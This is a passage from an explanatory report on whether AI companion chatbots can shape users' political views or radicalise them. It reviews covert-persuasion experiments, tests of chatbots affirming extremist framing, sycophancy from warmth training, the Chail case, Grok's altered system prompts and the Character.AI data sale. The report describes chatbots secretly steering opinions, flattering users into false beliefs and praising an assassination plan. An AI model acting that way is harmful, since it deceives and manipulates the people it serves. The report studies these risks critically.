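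Arguing from facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to raise support for a petition, but the least effective at getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16 points, compared with 21 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 24 for a strategy that could use every technique. All eight strategies worked, though, and the differences between them were fairly small.

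Part of the explanation may be that the AI changed some people's attitudes and prompted others to act. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. A companion could therefore get Derek to sign a petition against the hotel without changing his mind about it.

The effect on behavior can also be short-lived. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, an AI that explained what donations achieve raised the amount participants gave to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

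### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these trials, researchers arranged the initial conversation about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, comes closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants agreed to a study that might include persuasive material, then used the platform for four weeks before the experiment began. Those who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot.

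The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group, of 1,422 people, used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The second group used the ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

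Basic income was a favourable subject because few Americans have fixed opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work, money and AI. The instructions told the chatbot to define the policy and make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where this fitted naturally. The researchers also paid all participants for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

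The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to a daily news feature and put suggested topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% had seen a mention. Without these changes, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

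Covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a proposal for $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the first isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

The platform's two models could persuade people when they argued openly. In a separate experiment, they shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues had also tested a chatbot with covert instructions either to defend social media's effect on mental health or to give a balanced account. In this earlier test, they paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 SD. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks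 and undetectable after nine. Covert argument can therefore work when people are already talking about the subject.

### What if a companion reached everyone?

The average effect is again the share of people reached times the effect among them, where "reached" means having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The secret instructions raised the share reached by 51 percentage points among people who completed the final survey. This is less than the 60% who saw a mention, because some mentions didn't argue the assigned side.

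The estimated effect among people reached is 0.068 SD, which the researchers obtained by dividing 0.034 by 0.51. Multiplying 0.068 by 0.51 therefore has to give about 0.034, so that calculation can't confirm that the account is right. It allows some rough comparisons with a companion chatbot.

| Case | Share reached | Effect if reached (SD) | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment | 0.51 | 0.068 | 0.035 |
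| A companion reaches every user | 1 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Users are twice as responsive | 0.51 | 0.136 | 0.069 |
| Both | 1 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Every user has one open conversation | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If the standard deviation on the hotel scale is 25 points, a companion certain to reach Derek would move him by 1.7 points, or by 3.4 if he were also twice as responsive as the people in the experiment. A single open argument would move him by 9. A companion that always reached its users would match that only if they were more than five times as responsive as the people in the experiment.

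Low reach explains only part of the weak result, because even the people the chatbot reached changed their views about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation.

### Why more exposure did not produce more change

Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to bring up basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations during the experiment, but they were no more persuaded than the third with the fewest, who averaged 0.78.

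One likely reason is that each mention was brief. The sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. Someone who asks about a mortgage and gets two sentences on basic income sees little of the dense information that persuades people in other trials.

The effect may also have worn off between mentions. Among people who had a conversation that offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the covert group had moved by 0.099 SD. Among those who had one within a week, the covert group had moved by 0.059 SD. The researchers made these comparisons after seeing the data, and people who discussed money the day before a survey may differ from those who didn't. But if the effect fades within days, a companion that returned to a subject every night might maintain it.

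People who give a chatbot many chances to influence their political views may also be harder to persuade. Someone who often asks about the economy probably knows more about it and has firmer opinions.

The test was also too weak to rule out that the effect builds up over repeated conversations. Participants whom the chatbot reached averaged about 2.7 persuasive conversations. If every conversation added the same amount, each would have added about 0.025 SD, and the groups with the most and fewest openings would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment couldn't reliably detect. Weekly surveys didn't show the effect growing either, though most people had few or no persuasive conversations in any one week.

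If each of 56 nightly conversations moved Derek by 0.025 SD and the effects added up, he would move by 1.4 SD, or 35 points on the hotel scale. That is almost certainly far too high, because the tenth repetition of an argument rarely does as much as the first. If the effect doesn't build up at all, he would move by a point or two. The experiment can't show where between these figures the effect of a nightly companion would fall.

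### Who changes their mind

People who disagree at the start tend to move furthest, partly because they start further from full agreement. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, 48% of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Scimex reports that in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, chatbots that favoured a participant's own candidate strengthened that preference only slightly.

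Trust may affect how much people are persuaded. In the eight-week experiment, covert argument moved people who had trusted the platform beforehand by 0.060 SD and the rest by 0.021 SD, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The effect was also larger among the platform's heaviest users, which would matter for companion users, but most of the differences between subgroups were too uncertain to interpret.

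*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) looked at personality in the Talk2AI project, which assigned 770 Italian adults to discuss climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with an AI once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views. People reported more change if they were more trusting of AI, more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of thinking hard.

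If isolated people tend to be less outgoing, the result for extraversion suggests that they are less likely than others to feel persuaded. But people can feel persuaded without changing their minds. The researchers say that their measure captures a sense of having been influenced, and participants' confidence in their original arguments stayed fairly stable. The study also had no comparison group that went without persuasive conversations. Agreeable people may simply be more willing to tell a researcher that a conversation affected them.

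In one model, people's measured characteristics and the features of the conversation explained only about 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Allowing for other stable differences between people raised this to 55%. Those differences could include loneliness or a habit of choosing high numbers on rating scales.

Talk2AI didn't measure loneliness. The 2026 study of expert persuaders tested whether each of 14 characteristics changed the AI's lead over human persuaders, but not who is easiest for an AI to persuade. None of the trials described here reports a main result for lonely or isolated people. The large, well-known trials haven't tested loneliness as a moderator of persuasion by AI, though a lesser-known one may have. It is still a guess that Derek would respond more strongly than his colleague.

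### How often politics comes up

People seldom discuss specific political issues with general assistants. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, 0.3% about immigration and 0.7% about the war in Iran. About 0.7% were about the 2026 midterm elections, even though the conversations took place in the summer and early autumn before the vote and the participants were more politically engaged than the average voter.

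Velez and colleagues also quote figures from Anthropic for American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. A broader category, covering politics, public policy and social issues, made up 5.75%.

At these rates, someone who has one conversation a night would discuss immigration about once a year and something broadly political about 21 times. These are averages, and a man who lives near a proposed asylum hotel may talk about it every evening for a month while thousands of other users never mention immigration.

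None of these figures comes from a companion app. People often go to an assistant with a task, such as rewriting an email, and leave when it is done. They go to a companion to talk about their day, which for many people includes the news. Derek might bring up politics with Josie more often than with an assistant, particularly if nobody else will listen to him about it. He might equally want a rest from it. Memory could also make a difference, because it lets a companion bring up his worry about the hotel a week later.

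The share of conversations about politics may also be the wrong measure for companion apps, where a single conversation may run for years. It would be more useful to know how many users discuss politics in a given week, how long they spend on it and who brings it up. Without those figures, it is impossible to say how far the fourth premise holds for companion chatbots.

### How these trials differ from a long companion relationship

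Some of the differences suggest that the trials overstate a companion's influence, and others that they understate it.

- **Payment.** Participants earned money for taking part, and many of them had to discuss a chosen subject. Derek can go back to the football whenever he likes.
- **Time.** Most trials involved a single conversation with a stranger. Even the eight-week experiment gave people only three months with the chatbot, compared with Derek's two years.
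- **Direction.** Most of the trials tested whether an AI could win people over to a position it had been given. A companion is more likely to agree with its user, so these results are a poor guide to reinforcement.
- **Subject.** Views on basic income are fairly loose. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, which would include asylum.
- **Suspicion.** Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. People may be less guarded with a companion, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that this matters.
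- **Other people.** Participants went back to their families, friends and colleagues afterwards, but the trials didn't track whether any of them argued back. That could affect how much of a change Derek would keep.
- **Recruitment.** The participants had all volunteered for online studies. Someone who has withdrawn from most of his social life may be less likely to volunteer, and more likely to spend his evenings with a companion.

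## How companion chatbots respond to extremist beliefs

Because companions tend to agree with their users, the fourth premise needs a different test for reinforcement and radicalisation. The test is whether a companion's reply to someone who says a minority is plotting against them weakens that belief, strengthens it or leaves it unchanged. Researchers know a good deal about what chatbots reply, but much less about how those replies affect people.

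### How a feedback loop would work

Suppose Derek is angry about the asylum hotel one Tuesday night. The sequence that worries researchers has four steps.

1. Derek states a grievance: the council is keeping residents in the dark.
2. Josie validates it, replying that he is right to be angry and that councils do hide things.
3. Derek restates it more strongly, because somebody seems to have confirmed it. Now the council is lying on purpose.
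4. Nobody else hears this, so nobody objects, and the next exchange starts from the stronger version.

The Christchurch Call Foundation works with governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), the foundation's Paul Ash warns that private conversations with AI have fewer checks and balances than other platforms do.

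The way chatbots generate text may also keep the loop going. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so once Josie has agreed with Derek, that agreement influences later replies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of how people and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs, found that the strongest influence on the chatbot's messages was its tendency to stay consistent with its earlier ones. Some of the conversations appeared to start as role-play or fiction and gradually turn into real delusion.

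A loop like this doesn't have to run out of control. Suppose the first exchange makes Derek 2 points more suspicious on a 100-point scale, and each later exchange adds a fixed share, *r*, of what the previous one added. As long as *r* is below 1, the total levels off:

total increase = 2 ÷ (1 − *r*)

Derek ends up 4 points more suspicious if *r* is 0.5 and 20 points more suspicious if it is 0.9. A sister who argued with him often enough to lower *r* from 0.9 to 0.5 would prevent most of the increase, even if she never won an argument. Nobody has measured *r* for a companion chatbot.

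### Ten chatbots and 1,800 replies

Dukić and colleagues tested chatbots' replies in a July 2026 study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They chose six general assistants, three companion chatbots and Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social media platform that far-right extremists use. Two analysts posed as users and held separate ten-message conversations with each system. Both began with the same two messages, then followed a loose script and improvised.

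The conversations covered antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate, each with three kinds of user: those who were curious or aggrieved but not yet extremist, those who already held extremist views, and those who wanted to act on them. The analysts scored about 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). They counted replies scoring 4 or 5 as high risk, meaning the replies at least clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or hostility.

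| System | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| LLaMA (Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.AI | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |

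Without Arya, 54 replies were high risk, or one in 30. The companions had an average score of 2.0, and the general assistants 1.5. About 6% of the companions' replies were high risk, compared with 2% of the general assistants'. But Nomi and Gemini produced 36 of the 54 high-risk replies, and Character.AI had a lower average score than Gemini, so whether a company sells its product as a companion is only a rough guide to its risk. Dukić and colleagues also advise caution because they tested only three companions.

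The companions' main fault was agreeing too easily. Nomi affirmed the user's framing without challenging it in 49% of its replies, Replika in 42% and Character.AI in 21%. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok did so in 3% to 7%. The companions did challenge users in about a third of their replies, but usually briefly. Their replies averaged 61 words, compared with 393 for the general assistants. If people are persuaded mainly by large numbers of factual claims, as the trials suggest, a short reply may do little either to talk Derek out of a suspicion or to give him new reasons for it.

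Chatbots could sympathize with users without encouraging extremism. Emotional validation accompanied 39% of the replies that offered counterarguments, but only 4% of those that encouraged extremist views or actions. When classifying messages, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) similarly distinguishes validating a user's violent feelings from endorsing violence. Josie could tell Derek both that being kept in the dark is maddening and that there is no plot.

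### Risk over ten messages

Average risk in the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points and Replika's by 0.8, which together account for about half of the overall increase. Claude's didn't change. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a conversation about feminism in which Nomi gradually conceded until it replied, "I will no longer defend feminism". This fits the idea that a chatbot's earlier replies shape its later ones. When a mainstream system agreed uncritically, it did so again in its next reply 39% of the time.

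The increase may also have come from how the analysts ran the conversations. Dukić and colleagues told them to press harder wherever they found harmful framing or inconsistent reasoning, so the later messages were probably tougher tests than the first. The researchers had also set up the companions as "judgement-free", "edgy" and loyal friends, which could explain part of the gap with general assistants. Still, companions are meant to be customised, and Derek could easily have chosen those traits for Josie.

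The systems weren't reliably more careful when the user was considering action. The companions averaged 2.1 with users who weren't yet extremist, 1.8 with committed extremists and 2.0 with those considering action.

Dukić and colleagues report that conspiracy theories were the most common harm, appearing in 121 of the 216 high-risk replies, but Arya produced 104 of the 121. In the mainstream systems, high-risk replies encouraged political action, such as protesting or backing fringe candidates, about as often as they supported conspiracy theories. Such action is usually legal, but encouraging it is still political influence.

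The study found that none of the systems encouraged violence and that they nearly always pushed back against it. But when the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-olds in a separate test, Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

### The Elevate benchmark

The Christchurch Call Foundation has tested 11 chatbots with Elevate, a benchmark it developed with Digital Public Square. Windeler and Rice describe its three stages in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* The team first writes messages that a user vulnerable to radicalisation might send, based on open-source intelligence research. A panel, including people who work with those leaving violent extremism, then checks whether the messages are realistic. Finally, a simulated user talks to the chatbot, and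 judges score the whole conversation. The team compares AI judges with human ones and treats the experts' verdicts as the standard.

In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Mackenzie Rice of the foundation told Jankowicz (2026) that the benchmark uses two types of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios, the user wants information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give only a partial answer. In "expression" scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it ideologically. Expression scenarios are closer to how people use companion chatbots.

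A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges fail it. Rice told Jankowicz that the team didn't require unanimity because people disagree about what counts as harm at such an early stage. This is reasonable, but it means a two-to-one verdict counts the same as a unanimous one. If Derek's complaint about the hotel were a scenario, one judge might see an annoyed resident and another the start of a conspiracy theory. If the chatbot refused to discuss it, that might confirm his belief that nobody will listen.

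Elevate and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests show how chatbots reply to simulated users, but not how those replies affect people. They also assume the third step of the loop, because a script, an analyst or another model makes the simulated user more extreme. A real user might lose interest and change the subject. *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out that such tests rely on unstated theories of how users behave, and recommends replaying real conversations or training simulated users on them.

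### Training a chatbot to be warm

Companies want companion chatbots to be warm, which may make the chatbots more likely to agree with false beliefs. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies. Before and after this training, they tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

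On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user also stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the difference was 11 points.

The gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Anger and expressions of closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference. On this evidence, Josie would be more likely to give Derek a false answer after he told her he was miserable than after he told her how much she meant to him. If isolated people talk about sadness more than others do, they could get worse answers from the same product, even if they are no easier to persuade.

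Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, so the training process alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a test of refusals would probably miss these errors.

But the questions had correct answers, and many political questions don't. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may handle the trade-off better. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, warmth made an AI less persuasive when it argued against the experts. The two findings are compatible, because a warm companion might be poor at changing Derek's mind but quick to agree with what he already believes.

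### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 participants discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeing one made them less so. Participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

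This is better evidence for reinforcement than any test with simulated users, because the researchers measured a change in people's attitudes. It also suggests that one-sided facts made views more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds for companions, Josie would influence Derek's views less by saying she understands his anger than by listing five other councils that had kept similar plans quiet. But enjoying the conversations could keep him coming back, exposing him to more one-sided facts.

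The experiments measured ordinary political attitudes after short conversations. Becoming more certain about a policy isn't radicalisation. The results also don't show whether isolated people respond more strongly or whether the effect grows over months of agreement.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also weaken conspiracy beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then had a three-round conversation with an AI that argued against those reasons, while others talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

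Across nine trials of such dialogues, the average reduction in belief is 0.45 standard deviations. If belief follows a bell curve, someone who started at the middle of the population would end up believing less strongly than about two thirds of it. This is a large effect for a short conversation, and it counts against the idea that evidence can't persuade people who believe in conspiracies.

A companion may not have this effect. The researchers instructed the AI to argue, and participants had agreed to take part in a study. A companion may instead have instructions to be loyal, and its user can change the subject or the character's personality. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests, only 3% of the companions' replies refuted the user and also offered detailed guidance or resources, compared with 75% of Claude's. Since language models can produce such replies, the companions' low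 rate probably has more to do with how companies design them than with the limits of the technology.

If Derek mentioned the supposed plot to a companion that answered with evidence, his isolation could even make the conversation more valuable, because it might be the only correction he heard that week.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

The best-known case of a companion apparently encouraging political violence involves Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow and told police he had come to kill the Queen. According to BBC reports of the court case, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a Replika character he had created at the start of that month. The chatbot replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and it called his purpose of assassinating the Queen "very wise".

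Dukić and colleagues treat the case as a model of the closed loop, in which sustained affirmation helped turn a private fantasy into a belief that the killing would be moral. The order of events only partly fits this account, because the chatbot, Sarai, can't have given Chail an aim he already had. Earlier in 2021, before he created Sarai, he had applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indians.

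Chail was also seriously mentally ill. He believed that Sarai was an angel and that they would be together after his death. The judge accepted that he had become psychotic, but found that his homicidal thoughts and first steps to act on them came before the psychosis. In October 2023 he received a nine-year sentence, to begin in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital.

The messages therefore show that the chatbot reinforced Chail's plan in the last weeks before the attack, approving of it when almost any friend would have challenged it. Nobody can know whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without that approval. Because of his illness, the case is also weak evidence about people like Derek, who are lonely or isolated but know that their companion is an app.

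### Influence on beliefs or help with planning

Most of the later cases involve help with planning. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of technology, keeps a list of publicly known cases in which terrorists, other violent extremists or mass attackers used AI as an "operational assistant". By July 2026 the list had more than 30 entries, linked to over 70 deaths. This category covers help with carrying out violence, so the total is weak evidence of how often chatbots influence what attackers believe.

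Windeler and Rice report that the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the February 2026 attack. Someone who asks a chatbot for practical help with an attack may already have decided to carry it out.

A few cases suggest that chatbots can influence users' beliefs. ChatGPT reportedly reinforced the paranoid ideas of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother. A lawsuit against Google alleges that its Gemini chatbot, which Jonathan Gavalas regarded as his wife, led him to consider a mass-casualty event. But these accounts mainly describe personal delusions rather than political ideologies, and the claims about Gemini come from one side of a lawsuit.

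According to a 2025 article from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), there is no reason to believe that using chatbots that imitate murderers leads directly to violence. The article compares this fear with earlier claims about video games. According to another GNET article, long, emotionally responsive conversations may speed up radicalisation, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't prove a single causal pathway.

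### A theory of how AI contributes

The psychologist Jonas Kunst and colleagues place companions within a wider process in *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (2026). Their framework has four stages:

1. **Exposure:** recommendation algorithms show people extreme content because it holds their attention.
2. **Reinforcement:** personalised content and like-minded groups strengthen the new beliefs.
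3. **Group integration:** extremist networks, swarms of automated accounts and AI companions give people a sense of belonging and make them readier to act.
4. **Violent action:** a few people turn to violence.

The framework is a theory based on earlier research on radicalisation, personality and AI, and it doesn't show that companions have moved anyone from one stage to the next. The University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) lists social isolation among the vulnerabilities that AI could exploit. Milan Obaidi, one of the researchers, says there that AI doesn't create radicalisation "out of the blue" but can amplify existing psychological mechanisms.

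If companions belong in the third stage, where they mainly add to the belonging that an extremist network provides, they should be most dangerous to people already in contact with such a network. Derek, who has no such contact, would be at little risk from Josie alone. The feedback loop needs only a grievance and a chatbot that keeps agreeing, so under that account Josie alone could put him at risk. A study that followed aggrieved companion users with and without extremist contacts could help show which account is more accurate.

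## Who could steer a companion's politics, and when steering is manipulation

A companion that agrees with everybody expresses its user's political views without anyone having planned it. People can also give a companion political opinions on purpose, and its user may never find out who did. The table lists the main sources of influence. It includes training because training can tilt a chatbot's answers without anyone intending it.

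| Source | What it controls | What there is to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The model, its instructions, its memory and every user's chats | Support for the owner's views, or for laws that suit the company |
| The creator of a persona | One character's backstory and manner | Recruits for a cause, or a laugh |
| A state | The laws, licences and investors that the provider depends on | Less criticism at home, or influence abroad |
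| An advertiser or campaign | Whatever placement or data the provider sells | Sales, votes, donations, or opponents who stay at home |
| Training | The model's habits | Nothing political, though agreeable chatbots may keep customers |

### The provider

A provider can steer a chatbot most easily through the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the prompt for Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

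xAI said that an employee had made the change without permission, as the Associated Press (2025) reports. The company had given a similar explanation that February, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation (Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, covers that episode). If xAI's accounts are right, a single employee can change what a chatbot tells everyone, at least for a few hours.

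Musk has also steered Grok openly. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

People noticed the South Africa episode quickly because the replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. Grok's reply to one user included the claim that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject, SpaceDaily reports, and xAI then promised to publish its system prompts. With access to old prompts, people can also trace less obvious changes. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically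 pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, according to FlowingData (2025).

The same test would work less well on a companion. A provider could tell its characters to criticise the council only when a user's stored memories mention an asylum hotel. A journalist with a new account would see nothing unusual, and Derek has nobody to compare replies with.

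No comparable case involving a companion app is publicly known. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* suggests that AI companies are more likely to promote policies they have a stake in, such as a basic income for people who lose work to AI, than a position on abortion. Covert steering barely changed people's views, so the paper suggests that companies would have to argue openly to have much effect, and that open argument is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

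### The creator of a persona

Character.AI lets people write characters and share them with strangers. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, talked to one called Abu Mohammad al-Adna, whose creator described him as a senior Islamic State commander. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) reports that the character glorified Islamic State and tried to recruit Hall. Hall then briefly created an Osama bin Laden character, which also professed extremist beliefs.

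These tests show that the platform hosted such characters, not that terrorists were using them. Somebody seems to have made al-Adna as satire or to shock, and Hall sought out the conversation. Allen had mixed results with other characters. One named after the Christchurch attacker claimed to be a thermal camera from the future, but another, modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a place to start.

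Anyone can find a public persona by searching for it, but working out why its creator made it is harder. Finding one also doesn't guarantee its removal. Allen points out that Character.AI took down Disney characters after Disney threatened legal action, while many characters based on real extremists stayed up.

Hall warns that terrorists could go further and build chatbots to recruit people. This is still a forecast, and Allen gives reasons to doubt that it will come true on a large scale. A recruiting persona depends on users finding it and continuing to talk to it, and platforms and the authorities can take it down. Hall's comparison with the popularity of "sex-chatbots" is also weak, because wanting a romantic partner is very different from wanting a terrorist commander. But Allen doesn't dismiss the idea, because criminals have already built chatbots for fraud and hacking, and extremists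 often experiment with new technology.

Yeo (2026), in *When AI Agents Recruit*, likewise finds no evidence that anyone has organised the use of chatbots for radicalisation. Singapore detained two teenagers in 2024 who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots, but Yeo thinks the chatbots amplified beliefs they already held. Yeo worries more about AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Agents that ran fake social media accounts could look for vulnerable people, befriend them and invite them into private groups. Derek wouldn't have to search for a recruiter, because an agent would message him first. Chatbots are already persuasive enough for this, so the main obstacle may be keeping fake accounts open on platforms that try to remove them.

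### States, campaigns and advertisers

A state can steer a chatbot without access to the model if it can punish the company that runs it. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging app QQ after users shared replies that seemed disloyal to the Communist Party or to China. One was XiaoBing, which Microsoft designed for friendly conversation as much as for help with tasks. China's 2023 rules go further and require generative AI output to uphold "core socialist values". Users can more easily notice a refusal to answer than an argument the chatbot leaves out.

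Campaigns and advertisers have less control, because they depend on what the provider will sell them. A campaign could pay for a companion to mention a candidate, or buy data about users and contact them some other way. There is no well-documented case of a campaign doing either with a companion app. Paid remarks would be hard to detect unless the provider labelled them. If Josie told Derek that a certain councillor was the only one asking questions about the hotel, he couldn't tell from the remark whether somebody had paid for it.

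### Training that nobody meant to be political

Training can give a chatbot a political lean its owner doesn't want, even when the owner is trying to steer it. While xAI was pushing Grok right, Grok's answers to about a third of the New York Times' questions moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData.

Sycophancy is harder to find with a fixed list of questions, because a sycophantic model's answers shift with the user's opinions. Researchers would have to pose as users with different stated opinions, ask the same question each time, and compare the answers. Sycophancy is well documented, and it affects users whether or not anyone is trying to influence their politics.

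### Why private chats are political data

Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. In November, 42 attorneys general objected. The chats include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, some of them with characters posing as therapists (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and the company had also given risk scores to users it flagged.

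The attorneys general were concerned with privacy and children's safety, not elections. But a log of private chats can reveal more about someone's politics than a voter list can. Derek's log would show what he fears, which officials he distrusts, when he stopped voting and which of Josie's replies changed his mind. A campaign could use it to decide whether to try to win his vote or discourage him from voting.

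The wording of its messages would probably improve very little, since personal information hardly made the AI more persuasive in the large trials. The log would be more useful for choosing whom to contact and when.

A new owner of the app would also have Derek's attention every evening and could speak to him in Josie's voice, while a data broker who bought his log would still have to get his attention. The terms of the Character.AI sale matter for this reason.

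The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI selected it (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). It offered $10 million in cash. The contract it signed in November called for a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent, and Character.AI's privacy promises lapsed at closing (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The attorneys general complained that the buyer could then use the data as it liked, ignore deletion requests, or pass the data to a new owner without telling anyone. They also objected that the contract named no parent company and allowed foreign investors whose identities only Character.AI would learn. The Consumer Federation of America warned that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the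 chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.ai denied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the sale excluded the accounts and data of under-18s. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the buyer's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm.

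These terms meet the strongest objection about children, but adults must still rely mainly on the buyer's goodwill. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to maintaining its privacy standards. The November contract did not oblige the buyer to do so, and it required that the court impose no obligations the buyer hadn't accepted. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Many users might have said less if they had known about any of this. A Justice Department filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot telling a user that it offered a "safe, confidential space", but the company's privacy policy suggested that it could sell at least some chats (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

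### What counts as manipulation

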